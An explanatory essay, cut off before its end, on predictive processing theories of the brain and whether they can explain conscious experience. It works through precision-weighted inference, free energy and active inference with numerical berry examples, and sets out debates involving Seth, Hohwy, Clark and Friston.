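# Predictive processing and consciousness: can a brain that predicts its sensory input thereby have experience?

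## What predictive processing says the brain does

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy. They say the brain models the causes of its sensory input, uses the model to predict that input, and uses the prediction errors to correct the model or guide action. The approach began as an account of vision, and researchers have since extended it to movement, emotion and psychiatric illness. Some of them now hold that it, or a special form of it, explains conscious experience, while others use it only to describe what experience is like. Critics answer that even if a brain predicted its input perfectly, that would not explain why any of this feels like something.

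All these parties share the same basic machinery, and most of it is arithmetic on probabilities.

### Perception as inference

The central idea of predictive processing dates back to the 1860s, when the German physiologist and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing involves "unconscious inference", in which the brain interprets its input using past experience and the perceiver notices only the conclusion. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* credits Helmholtz as the first to describe perception this way. The brain has to infer what caused its input because different causes can produce the same input. A small image on the retina can come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. A drawn disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could depict a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. People see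 a bump because the brain assumes that light comes from above, as it usually does. If they turn the page upside down, they see a dent. They don't choose what they see, and learning about the assumption doesn't change it.

Most vision science in the twentieth century held that cells early in the visual pathway detect simple features, cells further along combine these into more complex ones, and a percept emerges at the top. Predictive processing reverses the main direction of flow. In *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, the philosopher Daniel Williams describes higher areas of the cortex sending predictions down to lower areas, which pass back up only the difference between the predicted and actual input.

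In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a neural circuit that could carry out this idea. They wanted to explain why some cells in the visual cortex fire vigorously at a line of the right orientation but fall quiet when the line extends beyond the cell's receptive field, the patch of the visual scene to which the cell responds. Physiologists call this endstopping, and it is odd behavior for a cell that detects lines. Rao and Ballard suggested that the cell carries an error signal, and that a long line silences it because the rest of the brain has already predicted the line.

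To test the suggestion, Rao and Ballard simulated a small network with two levels of model neurons above an input image. Three modules on the first level each received a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and a single module on the second level covered all three patches. They trained the network on several thousand patches from five natural images, only to predict the level below as well as possible. The first-level neurons came to respond most strongly to edges and bars at particular angles, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do. When Rao and Ballard then presented bars of different lengths, the model's error neurons responded strongly to a short bar and hardly at all to a long one.

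This happens because the model was trained on natural images, in which a bar in one patch usually continues into the next. The second level receives input from a wider area, so it predicts a long bar well and a short one badly. Of the 32 error neurons in the central module, 28 lost more than half their peak response when the bar grew long. When Rao and Ballard cut the connections down from the second level, only 5 showed that drop.

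This matches the physiology well, even though the model was not fitted to recordings from real cells. The match does not establish how the cortex produces these effects. Rao and Ballard themselves noted that lateral inhibition between neighbouring cells could produce some of them, and that their equations can be rewritten in that form.

### One cycle, from prediction to learning

The network contains a generative model, which is a model of how hidden causes produce sensory input. In *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2019) contrasts it with a system that only sorts pictures into cats and dogs. A generative model can produce cat-like patterns of input from the hypothesis "cat", and it recognises a cat when this hypothesis reproduces the incoming pattern.

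In each pair of neighbouring levels, the higher one holds an estimate, for example that a dark bar lies at 45 degrees across a certain region. It uses this estimate to predict the lower level's activity and sends the prediction down. The lower level subtracts the prediction from its actual activity and sends the difference, called the prediction error, back up. The higher level then adjusts its estimate to reduce the error. The level above it also predicts this estimate and pulls it toward that prediction. This exchange runs at every level at once until the estimates stop changing, which happens quickly for a steady image. The final estimates are the network's interpretation of the image.

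Perception adjusts the estimates while the model stays fixed. Learning uses the same errors to adjust the model, on a slower timescale. If an error persists, the connections that generated the prediction change a little, in proportion to the error multiplied by the activity of the cells that hold the estimate. Both quantities are present at the connection itself, so learning doesn't require an external signal that supplies the right answer. Neuroscientists call rules of this type Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

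### How much an error should count

How far an error should move an estimate depends on how reliable the input is compared with the system's prior belief. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, illustrates this with an animal that has to judge the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The example that follows is a simplified version with round numbers.

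Suppose the food is a berry. From experience the animal expects berries of 20 millimetres, with a variance of 4. This is its prior, the probabilities it gives to different sizes before it looks. Now its eyes deliver a reading of 26 millimetres, and readings of this quality have a variance of 2. The prediction error is 6. *Perceptual multistability* (2025), a review that applies these ideas to ambiguous images and psychiatric disorders, states the rule for combining the two: the posterior mean, which is the best estimate after looking, equals the prior mean plus the prediction error scaled by the reliabilities. In the berry's case:

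posterior mean = 20 + [4 / (4 + 2)] × (26 − 20) = 24

The estimate moves two thirds of the way from the prior to the reading, because the reading is twice as reliable. This reliability is called precision, and it is the inverse of the variance. The prior has a precision of 1/4 and the reading has a precision of 1/2.

Now let dusk fall, so that readings have a variance of 12. The animal has the same expectation and gets the same reading of 26:

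posterior mean = 20 + [4 / (4 + 12)] × (26 − 20) = 21.5

At dusk, the error is still 6 millimetres, but it shifts the estimate by only 1.5 millimetres. The animal is also less sure of its estimate, with a posterior variance of 3, compared with about 1.3 in good light.

A brain need not do this calculation explicitly. In the circuit that Bogacz describes, two errors, each divided by its variance, gradually change the estimate. In good light the estimate starts at 20, where the input pushes it up with a strength of (26 − 20)/2 = 3 and the prior exerts no pull. As the estimate rises, the push weakens and the prior's downward pull grows. The estimate stops at 24, where the push, (26 − 24)/2, and the pull, (24 − 20)/4, both equal 1. On this account, a percept settles when the two weighted errors balance, even though neither error is zero.

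In Bogacz's own version, the light an object reflects grows with its area, and so with the square of its diameter. The animal expects a size of 3 and receives a light intensity of 2, which by itself would suggest a size of about 1.4. Both variances are 1, so the prior and the input are equally reliable, but the estimate settles near 1.6, much closer to the size the input suggests. This is because a size of 3 would have produced an intensity of about 9, making an input of 2 almost impossible. When the relation between cause and input is nonlinear, equal reliability does not guarantee an estimate halfway between the prior and the size suggested by the input.

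The brain also has to estimate precision, and it can get it wrong. An animal that gave its view at dusk as much precision as its view at noon would let noise distort its estimates. One that gave its prior far too much precision would go on seeing 20-millimetre berries whatever was on the bush. Much of the later work on altered experience and psychiatric illness centres on errors of this kind. Bogacz notes that the framework can also treat attending to a feature as reducing the variance assigned to it, so that errors about it count for more.

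The animal can also learn these quantities. Under the tutorial's rules, the prior mean moves towards the average of the sizes the animal has inferred, and the prior variance moves towards the average squared distance from that mean. So after a summer of large berries, a berry of 24 millimetres produces hardly any error.

### Variational free energy

The calculations above were easy because they involved one quantity and bell-shaped distributions. In general, to get an exact answer, the brain would have to add up the probability of its input under every possible cause, which becomes infeasible when many causes interact. Statisticians instead start with an approximate posterior, a guess at the right probabilities, and improve it step by step by lowering a quantity they can compute, called variational free energy and usually written F. Its mathematical form resembles that of free energy in thermodynamics,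 but *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) warns against confusing the two.

Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, give the most useful way to break it up:

F = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy is the average log probability of the input under the current belief. It is high when the belief makes the input likely. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. A belief that fits every small fluctuation in the input has high accuracy but also high complexity. Whyte and colleagues explain that penalizing complexity is useful because a model can always fit noisy data more closely, but one that keeps doing so will predict the next observation badly.

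A case with only two possible causes makes this concrete. The numbers come from Heins, in *Computing the variational free energy in categorical models*; the berry does not. A berry is either ripe or unripe, with equal prior probability. It looks red. Ripe berries look red with probability 0.8 and unripe ones with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives a posterior of 0.8 for ripe. With natural logarithms, three beliefs the animal might hold have these scores:

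| Belief (ripe, unripe) | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (the prior, not updated) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (the exact posterior) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1, 0 (certainty) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

F falls from 0.916 to 0.693 as belief moves from the prior to the posterior. If belief overshoots to certainty, F rises back to 0.916, so with these numbers, being certain gives the same F as ignoring the evidence.

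The minimum value of F is 0.693, the negative logarithm of 0.5, which is the overall probability that a berry looks red. The literature calls this number "surprise", though it measures how improbable the input is under the model and need not correspond to anyone feeling surprised. F reaches this minimum only when the approximate posterior is exactly right. So a system that lowers F improves its guess about the causes, and if it also adjusts its model, it can make its input less improbable over time.

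*Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory and the experiments, shows that when all the distributions are bell-shaped, F is a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision, plus some terms that depend only on the variances. The first berry example confirms this. The sum is smallest at an estimate of 24 millimetres, where it is 2²/2 + 4²/4 = 6. It is 6²/2 + 0 = 18 at 20 millimetres and 0 + 6²/4 = 9 at 26 millimetres.

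### Two meanings of "prediction"

In everyday speech a prediction is about the future, but in predictive processing it can be about the present. The animal in the berry example predicted what signals its eyes should be sending now if the berry measured 20 millimetres, then corrected that hypothesis. Rao and Ballard's network worked on still images, so it had no future events to forecast. In *Predictive Coding with Neural Transmission Delays*, Hogendoorn and Burkitt (2019) explain that conventional models of predictive coding estimate what is happening, by having higher areas predict the activity of lower ones, rather than forecast what is going to happen. They call the use of "prediction" for both "somewhat unfortunate".

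The literature often conflates predicting current sensory input with forecasting future input. *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* defines predictions as expectations about "forthcoming" input, and *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes top-down processing as an attempt to predict future input. Both then describe a hierarchy of downward predictions and upward errors, which does not itself require forecasting.

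Some models do predict future input. In *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018) trained a simple network on film clips of animals moving in natural settings, using 280 milliseconds of film to predict the next 40. Its units came to resemble cells in the visual cortex. Like real cells, they weighted the most recent input most heavily, a feature that earlier models had not reproduced. A comparison network that learned to represent its input compactly, without regard to the direction of time, did not reproduce it either. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway*, Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026) combined both meanings of prediction in one network. Its lowest group of units predicts the next frame of a film, and each higher group predicts what the group below will do a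 moment later. Of the models they compared, this one came closest to the tuning of real visual cells.

A working brain may be unable to keep the two apart, because signals between brain areas take time. By the time a higher area has received signals about a moving ball, estimated its position and sent a prediction back, the ball has moved and the prediction no longer fits the input. Hogendoorn and Burkitt argue that the downward signal keeps error low for a moving object only if it predicts where the object will be when the signal arrives. Estimating the present then requires forecasting a fraction of a second ahead.

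The difference matters for theories of consciousness because they rely on different meanings of "prediction". If experience is the brain's best current estimate of what is out there, the brain needs only to estimate the present and make the short forecasts needed to compensate for delays. A theory that ties experience to planning needs longer forecasts of what input would follow from different actions. Theories about the regulation of the body can involve either meaning, since a reflex that corrects a drop in temperature needs only a present estimate and a set point, while eating before hunger sets in needs a forecast. Claims about how a brain acquires its knowledge often rest on forecasting too. Clark's example is grammar, which a system can learn by repeatedly trying to predict the next word. Evidence for one kind of prediction therefore does little to support a theory that needs the other.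 Endstopped cells, for example, may show that the cortex cancels input it can already explain, but not that it forecasts.

### Acting to make a prediction come true

An animal can get rid of an error by changing the input instead of revising its estimate. In *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, Clark imagines predicting that he is looking at his cat when his sensory input doesn't match. He could switch to predicting that he is looking at a computer screen, or he could turn his head and eyes until the cat is in view, which would make the original prediction true.

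The neuroscientist Karl Friston did most of the work of extending prediction to action. He proposes that to reach for a berry, the brain predicts the signals that muscles and joints would be sending if the arm were already stretched out, whereas on the ordinary view it computes a command and sends it to the muscles. Because the arm is not stretched out, there is an error, and reflexes in the spinal cord cancel it by contracting muscles until the predicted signals arrive. Good evidence that the arm is lying still would normally correct the prediction, so the brain has to lower that evidence's precision, or weight, for long enough to move.

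Some actions improve the sensory input. Clark mentions chickens, which bob their heads to gain depth information that they cannot get by keeping still. The animal at dusk could step closer to the bush. If that reduced the variance of its reading from 12 to 2, the same reading of 26 would move the estimate to 24 instead of 21.5.

Reflexes can work with variational free energy alone, which concerns input the animal already has. Choosing between longer plans requires evaluating input that has not arrived yet. The theory scores these plans with a second quantity, expected free energy. Plans score better if they are expected to meet the animal's preferences and reduce its uncertainty.

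### Four names and what they commit one to

Writers often use the names of these theories interchangeably. Clark says in the 2019 talk that "the Bayesian brain", "predictive processing" and "hierarchical predictive coding" all stand for roughly the same picture. When judging evidence, it is better to keep them apart. Clark's own *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) distinguishes the general view that the brain is a many-level prediction engine from a specific proposal about how the engine works.

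Predictive coding is the specific proposal that some neurons carry estimates and others carry errors, with predictions going down the hierarchy and errors going up. Because it is so detailed, it is the most likely of the four to be wrong, and experiments on neurons can provide direct evidence against it. Scalp recordings test it less precisely. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* (Gómez, Arjona and colleagues, 2026) explains that these recordings add together activity from different layers and regions of the cortex.

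Predictive processing is the broader family of theories that includes predictive coding, and it claims less about the brain's wiring. It requires that the brain predict its input from an internal model and use the errors, but it does not specify which cells do what. If physiologists found no dedicated error neurons, that would cast serious doubt on the standard form of predictive coding, but other theories in the family could still be true.

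Active inference holds that action, as well as perception, minimises free energy. Researchers have used its well-developed mathematical toolkit to model a wide variety of behaviour. Whyte and colleagues, who include Friston and other leading proponents, say that the novelty of active inference lies in its generality rather than in unique predictions, and that many narrower models are consistent with it or equivalent to it. A good fit between an active inference model and someone's behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because a rival model may fit just as well.

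The widest claim is Friston's free energy principle, which states that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising free energy. It applies to bacteria as much as to brains. Predictive coding follows from it only with extra assumptions, chiefly that the distributions involved are bell-shaped, and *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026) treats predictive coding as one of several neural implementations of the principle. Support for the principle therefore does not show that the brain's circuits use predictive coding. The principle's breadth is also a problem for using it to explain consciousness, because if every living thing minimises free energy, doing so cannot be what separates conscious systems from the rest, unless bacteria have experiences.

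### What a theory of consciousness would have to explain

The word "consciousness" is at least as ambiguous as "prediction". In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two of its meanings. Information is access-conscious when it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. When someone burns a hand, pulls it away, says "that hurts" and decides to buy an oven glove, information about the burn is access-conscious. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. The felt pain of the burn is an example. From here on, "experience" means phenomenal consciousness.

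Access concerns what information does, so prediction might explain it. A precise estimate high in the hierarchy could plausibly reach speech and planning where an imprecise one would not. Experience is harder to explain this way. The hard problem, which David Chalmers named in 1995, is to explain why any physical or computational process is accompanied by experience. Whyte and colleagues describe it as explaining why some physical structures generate subjective experience and others do not. Rao and Ballard's network already had predictions, errors, estimates and learning, and it ran on an ordinary computer of the 1990s. Few people would think it saw anything. If it didn't, prediction alone is not enough for experience, and a predictive theory of experience has to include something else that a brain does.

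Most attempts to get from prediction to experience go through a world model, a generative model rich enough to represent objects, space, time and the consequences of action. The first link to test is from prediction to the world model. Rao and Ballard's network learned edges and combinations of edges, but Clark thinks a powerful enough system might extract tables, chairs, cats and dogs simply by trying to predict its sensory flow. Experiments can address whether an infant could learn this from the input it gets, and how much would have to be in place at birth. The second link is from the world model to experience. Suppose a system represents a room, itself in the room, and what would happen if it reached for a cup. Someone who thinks the system thereby has experience must explain why running such a model should feel like anything, or name the further feature that makes the difference.

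## Prediction as a way to describe experience, not a theory of why it exists

Researchers can use predictive processing to study consciousness without claiming that prediction produces experience. Hohwy (2014), in *Consciousness in the predictive mind*, accepts that predictive processing cannot solve the hard problem, because we can easily conceive of a system that minimises prediction error and feels nothing. He also doubts that minimising error is enough for experience, since very simple organisms may do it too. He recommends the more modest approach of assuming that a creature is conscious and then asking how prediction could explain features of its experience, such as unity and a first-person perspective.

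The philosopher Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Anil Seth argue in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates* (2020) that predictive processing is useful to the science of consciousness partly because it is not itself a theory of consciousness.

### What a neural correlate leaves out

Since about 1990, neuroscientists have been looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal brain activity sufficient for a conscious state, such as being awake rather than anaesthetised, or for a particular content, such as seeing a face rather than a house. Suppose scans show that one region becomes active whenever people consciously see a patch of stripes. Hohwy and Seth, following Chalmers, call such a correlate arbitrary. Even if it is reliable, it doesn't explain why this activity goes with seeing stripes or indicate what else would activate the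 region. They want systematic correlates, where brain activity varies along dimensions that match those of the experience, so that someone who knew the activity could work out what the experience was like.

To find brain activity that helps explain an experience, researchers need to know what the activity does, and Hohwy and Seth think a general theory of the brain should tell them. If researchers know only that some activity accompanies seeing stripes, they can't use it to explain why people see stripes. By contrast, "a precise error about orientation" describes the activity's role in the brain, which it would have even if no one were studying experience.

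A neutral vocabulary would also help a divided field. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites one review that counted over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found only 15% of experiments on these theories had results that challenged one.

Hohwy and Seth apply their proposal to three known difficulties in the search for neural correlates of consciousness. One difficulty is how being conscious at all relates to being conscious of something. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and the viewer's perception alternates between them although neither picture changes. Scans can show which brain activity goes with which percept. But the viewer was already conscious before the scan, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out, so the scans show how a conscious brain selects a content, not what makes that content conscious. Predictive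 processing uses the same quantities to describe the content and the overall state of consciousness. A content is a hypothesis about some local cause, while the overall state depends on how errors and predictions circulate through the whole system. In sleep, for example, the brain may expect imprecise sensory input and so give errors less weight everywhere. The anaesthetic propofol seems to disrupt the downward signals.

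Another difficulty is that correlation can't distinguish the basis of an experience from its causes and effects. If three brain events in a row always accompany seeing a face, the first may only lead to the experience and the last may only follow from it. Hohwy and Seth suggest asking what each brain area contributes to the exchange of predictions and errors. They cite Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues, who used a predictive coding model of rivalry and found evidence that activity in the prefrontal cortex is not just an after-effect of the switch between percepts.

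The remaining difficulty is action. Most theories of consciousness neglect it, even though people move their eyes, heads and hands to see. In predictive processing, perceiving and acting are two ways of reducing prediction error, so one model can cover both. Hohwy and Seth point to a simulation of rivalry in which the percept switches because the model assumes that the world can change and keeps sampling it.

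Hohwy and Seth add that most leading theories of consciousness give a role to top-down signals and to the reduction of uncertainty, and that predictive processing has both. This overlap supports predictive processing less than it seems to because, as Schlicht and Dołęga (2021) note in *You can't always get what you want*, Hohwy and Seth picked out as common ground features that are also the core of their own framework.

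### The real problem

Seth calls the wider programme the "real problem". In Technology Networks' *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks*, he places it between the hard problem and the so-called easy ones, such as how perception and cognition work. The real problem is how to explain, predict and control the properties of consciousness in terms of mechanisms in the brain and body. A solution would let a researcher say why a mechanism goes with a certain kind of experience, predict the experience from the mechanism, and change one by changing the other.

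In *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (Sobrado, 2024), Seth gives an example that doesn't involve prediction. The neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi argued that every conscious experience is both unified and informative. If they are right, brain activity should have both properties during conscious states and perhaps lack them otherwise. An older proposal, that consciousness depends on neurons firing in synchrony, addressed only unity. Absence seizures are a problem for that proposal, because neurons synchronise too much during them and the person loses consciousness.

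Seth uses prediction to explain the contents of consciousness and the experience of being a self. He told Sobrado that the framework "does not tell you why a thing is conscious", but that it might explain why experiencing redness differs from experiencing pain. Seth and Hohwy (2020) similarly ask for theories *for* consciousness science, perhaps more than theories *of* consciousness. They think theories that equate consciousness with a single process will struggle to explain its many different properties.

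Seth also hopes that the hard problem will fade as these explanations accumulate, much as the mystery of what makes matter alive faded in biology. That hope could fail even if the explanations succeed, because researchers could explain in detail why red differs from pain and still find it baffling that either feels like anything.

### Controlled hallucination

Seth's best-known idea about the contents of experience goes further than predictive processing requires. In *Being You* (2021), he calls perception a "controlled hallucination", a phrase he first heard from the psychologist Chris Frith. In the standard account, errors keep the brain's predictions tied to the causes of its sensory signals. Seth adds that the content of the predictions determines what a person experiences, and that people never experience the sensory signals themselves.

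"Prediction" here means the brain's current best hypothesis after errors have corrected it, not what the person expected beforehand. In the berry example from the previous section, the animal expected 20 millimetres, but its estimate settled at 24. If the animal has experiences and Seth is right, it sees a berry of 24 millimetres, and a smaller one at dusk. The arithmetic doesn't imply this, because it would be the same if experience followed the raw reading of 26, or if the animal experienced nothing.

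Seth holds that there is a world outside the mind, although the word "hallucination" suggests otherwise. In Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Reality*, he borrows John Locke's distinction between primary qualities, such as solidity, which an object has whether or not anyone perceives it, and secondary qualities, such as colour, which exist only in relation to a perceiver. A bus is solid and will injure anyone who steps in front of it. Seth calls the way the bus appears a controlled hallucination. He thinks perception and ordinary hallucination lie on a continuum and differ in how firmly sensory input ties the brain's hypotheses to their causes in the world.

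Some critics find this circular. The philosopher Dan Zahavi argues that if everything the senses deliver is a construction of the brain, then so is the brain that neuroscientists study, and the theory undermines its own foundation. IAI's *Reality is not a controlled hallucination* contains a similar objection. The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh is unconvinced by Seth's theory overall but defends him here. In *"Being You. A New Science of Consciousness" by Anil Seth*, Lundh (2026) reads the book as saying that the brain keeps testing its constructions against the input, so they are not *just* constructions. This seems right, since a hypothesis the brain constructs can also be true. But Seth invites the objection when he calls the causes of sensory signals "ultimately unknowable". If people could know nothing about the causes, they couldn't say that the predictions track them. Seth needs only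 the weaker claim that people know the world through inferences that can be wrong.

*Is Perceptual Experience Controlled Hallucination?* raises a different worry, that experience needs the world because it forms as a moving body interacts with its surroundings. Dreams are an obvious difficulty for this view, because a dreamer has experiences while hardly interacting with anything. A defender could reply that dreaming depends on earlier interaction. Hohwy and Seth allow for this when they distinguish action that experience requires at every moment from action it requires at some point in the organism's history.

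### Seeing a cup and feeling dread

The difference between seeing an object and feeling an emotion shows how a mapping from mechanism to experience might work. According to predictive processing, when a woman looks at a cup on her desk, her brain's hypothesis predicts both her current visual input and how it would change if she leaned to the left or turned the cup round. Hohwy and Seth suggest that such conditional predictions contribute to the sense that an object, including its hidden parts, is really present. If so, the cup should look like a solid object with a far side, some distance away. An afterimage should not, because it moves with the eyes and never reveals another side. Seth observes that people do experience afterimages as unreal.

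Now the phone rings, and the hospital's number comes up. Her heart pounds and her stomach tightens. Her brain is predicting these signals too, but it uses them to track how well it is regulating her body and has little need to represent the shape or position of the organs that send them. In 80,000 Hours' *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness*, Seth says he knows he has a spleen only from textbooks. On Seth's view, the character of an emotion comes from predictions about how different actions would affect the body's present and future condition. Dread should therefore feel bad and urgent, without seeming to have a far side or to be at any distance from her.

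On this account, seeing an object and feeling dread differ because the predictions involved concern different signals and serve different purposes. A list of the brain regions active in each case would not explain why dread, unlike a seen object, does not seem to have a far side. The mapping between predictions and experience offers a reason, and researchers could show it to be wrong, for example by finding people who lack the conditional predictions about objects but still see them as fully present.

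The account explains differences among emotions less well. Lundh asks about pride, shame and guilt, which some psychologists think regulate self-esteem and relationships rather than physiology. Guilt about a lie and dread of a diagnosis might involve much the same predictions about the heart and stomach. To tell them apart, the account would have to include predictions about other people. Predictive processing allows for these, and Seth's account of the self includes how people perceive others' perceptions of them. But if such predictions are needed, the character of an emotion would not come from bodily predictions alone.

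### The structure of seeing

The philosopher Michael Madary makes a related case for vision. He leaves the hard problem aside because he isn't sure predictive processing has anything new to contribute to it. He follows Nagel's suggestion that the structure of perception may be open to objective description even if the description leaves something out.

Madary takes his description from Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. People see a table from one side at a time, yet they see it as a solid object. Around 1900 Husserl proposed that they do this by anticipating how its appearance will change when they or the table moves, and having those anticipations fulfilled. Anticipations can be more or less definite. When someone leans in to look closely at one thing, everything else in view becomes vaguer.

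Madary finds a counterpart for each of these features in predictive processing. The brain's predictions correspond to the anticipations, and their probabilities capture how definite the anticipations are. Each movement of the eyes or body prompts new predictions. The match carries some weight because Husserl, who wrote long before the theory existed, can't have tailored his description to it. The match also requires a particular kind of prediction, about how things will look after a movement. Rao and Ballard's network only interpreted still images and made no such predictions.

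But a good match does not show that the theory is true. David Marr's older theory of vision, in which information flows mainly upwards, includes a stage that represents the depth of visible surfaces but not the hidden sides of objects. Ray Jackendoff and Jesse Prinz have both pointed out how closely this fits the way things look. If two theories with opposite directions of information flow can both match the structure of experience, the match is no reason to prefer one of them.

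### Does the mapping explain experience?

One way to test whether a mapping explains anything is to check whether it supports conclusions about new cases. The mapping in the berry example passes, at least in principle, because anyone who knows the two variances can calculate how far the berry's apparent size should shift at dusk. This would explain why an experience has one character rather than another.

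Describing experience in terms of prediction would not explain why there is any experience. Schlicht and Dołęga argue that even complete knowledge of which brain states go with which experiences would probably not reveal why they go together. Marvan and Havlík, in *Is predictive processing a theory of perceptual consciousness?*, add that prediction may only prepare the contents that some other mechanism then makes conscious. Both objections count against predictive processing as a full theory of consciousness. They do little to weaken the more modest position that prediction describes the experience of a creature already assumed to be conscious.

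Schlicht and Dołęga also object that the framework is too vague to pick out mechanisms. This seems to me more damaging than their other objection, because it concerns something Hohwy and Seth do promise. Michael Spratling's alternative to Rao and Ballard's circuit divides where theirs subtracts and groups the neurons differently, so that the signals going up carry information about the most likely cause instead of errors. Both circuits count as predictive processing, but they would lead a researcher to look for different things in the same tissue. The philosopher Rosa Cao goes further, arguing that one can redescribe the signals in traditional, non-predictive terms without changing any empirical consequence.

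An experiment by Peter Kok and Floris de Lange shows the difficulty. They scanned the brains of twenty people looking at shapes like Pac-Men, three of which lined up so that viewers saw a triangle that wasn't there. In the primary visual cortex, activity rose where the illusory triangle lay and fell where the Pac-Men were. Kok and de Lange used predictive coding to interpret the results, but they could not tell whether the responses reflected a prediction, a violated prediction or both.

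Hohwy and Seth could answer that specific models will settle such questions, as Weilnhammer's model partly did for rivalry. That is fair, but the credit then belongs to those models rather than to predictive processing in general. It also makes the framework's claimed compatibility with most leading theories of consciousness less of an advantage. Those theories disagree about which brain areas matter, and Schlicht and Dołęga say the framework fits them all because it makes no prediction that would rule any of them out.

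Lundh mainly criticizes Seth's book, which he thinks goes from describing experience to reducing it. Seth writes that top-down predictions "do not merely bias our perception. They *are* what we perceive." Lundh objects that people also experience the process of perceiving, when they feel unsure, surprised or confused, and that they can attend to how things look from where they stand, as painters do. He also finds Seth's view of perception too passive, with little about exploring the world by moving through it.

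There are decent replies to most of these objections. Seth's sentence is about what people perceive, so it need not be a claim about why perceiving feels like anything. Predictive processing can also accommodate the experiences Lundh lists. The brain's estimate of how precise its own hypotheses are could correspond to feeling unsure, and a hierarchy that represents both a table's lasting shape and its changing appearance gives the painter something to attend to. As for passivity, Hohwy and Seth make action one of their three tests, though the book covers it less.

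But these replies give up the claim that experience contains only the brain's best guess about the world. Lundh himself suggests that consciousness may have more to do with prediction errors and the work of handling them, since people absorbed in a practised skill can lose the sense of deliberately acting. Marvan and Havlík offer a counterexample to a similar view. Someone looking steadily at a familiar book keeps seeing its colour and shape without needing to update them. Researchers can state both proposals in the framework's terms, but the framework alone does not show which is right.

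Hohwy and Seth think that parts of predictive processing may one day develop into a theory of consciousness. This would require finding what is special about the way conscious creatures minimise error. They mention two candidates: the ability to model the consequences of actions not yet taken, and a model that covers a longer span of time.

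## Experience as the inference that guides planning

Hohwy and Seth's suggestion that consciousness may involve modelling actions not yet taken is close to Karl Friston's view. Friston wrote in 2017 that consciousness is "nothing grander than inference about my future", a line quoted in Closer To Truth's *Friston's Free-Energy Principle and Active Inference*. He thinks a mind appears when a system's inference has "temporal thickness or counterfactual depth", so that it extends into the future and covers what would follow from different actions.

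A bacterium that swims towards sugar is responding to sugar it already senses, whereas a person who packs an umbrella is planning for rain that may never fall. If experience requires planning of this kind, bacteria presumably have no experience, even though the free energy principle applies to them.

### Scoring a plan

Active inference scores plans by their expected free energy, written G, which Whyte and colleagues break into three parts:

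G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Lower scores are better. Risk measures how far the observations the animal expects under a plan differ from the ones it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world, as when it looks around a dark room. Novelty measures how much it expects to learn about how states produce observations, for example whether ripe berries on an unfamiliar bush turn red. The formula subtracts novelty because learning counts in a plan's favour.

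Suppose an animal has time to inspect only one of two bushes before nightfall. It prefers to see red berries, which the model represents as a preferred probability of 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green. The animal is 90% sure that the berries on the shaded bush are ripe, but in the shade, ripe berries look red and unripe ones look green only 75% of the time. It is 50% sure that the berries on the sunlit bush are ripe, and there, ripe berries always look red and unripe ones always look green. The animal knows both bushes well, so novelty is zero.

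At the shaded bush, the chance of seeing red is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The ambiguity there is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.56. At the sunlit bush, the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.

| Plan | Chance of seeing red | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the shaded bush | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Inspect the sunlit bush | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

The sunlit bush has the better score, although the animal is less likely to see red there, because looking at it will show whether its berries are ripe. The theory then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of −G for each plan and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The animal picks the sunlit bush with a probability of about 0.59.

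Hunger or novelty could reverse the choice. If hunger raised the animal's preference for red to 0.99, the scores would be 1.34 for the shaded bush and 1.61 for the sunlit one. If instead the shaded bush were unfamiliar, and inspecting it offered 0.4 of novelty, its score would drop from 0.59 to 0.19. The same sum therefore covers seeking both rewards and information.

Whyte and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual account of choice. The model assumes that the animal will get what it prefers, and infers which course of action would most probably lead to that outcome. Choosing is then another inference, so the theory can describe perception and planning in the same terms.

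### Three commitments

Whyte and colleagues did not begin with a theory of consciousness. They reviewed the active inference models that researchers had built of visual awareness, attention, emotion and self-awareness, and looked for what the modellers had all assumed when they matched these models to experience. They call the result a minimal theory. Following the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, they divide it into a hard core, which supporters hold fixed, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that supporters can revise when an experiment goes against them. The core has three commitments:

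- All behaviour, conscious or unconscious, minimises variational and expected free energy.
- What a person is conscious of corresponds to the brain's posterior over the hidden states of the world, the body or the brain itself.
- A posterior is conscious if it is slow enough and precise enough to inform a choice between mutually exclusive possibilities.

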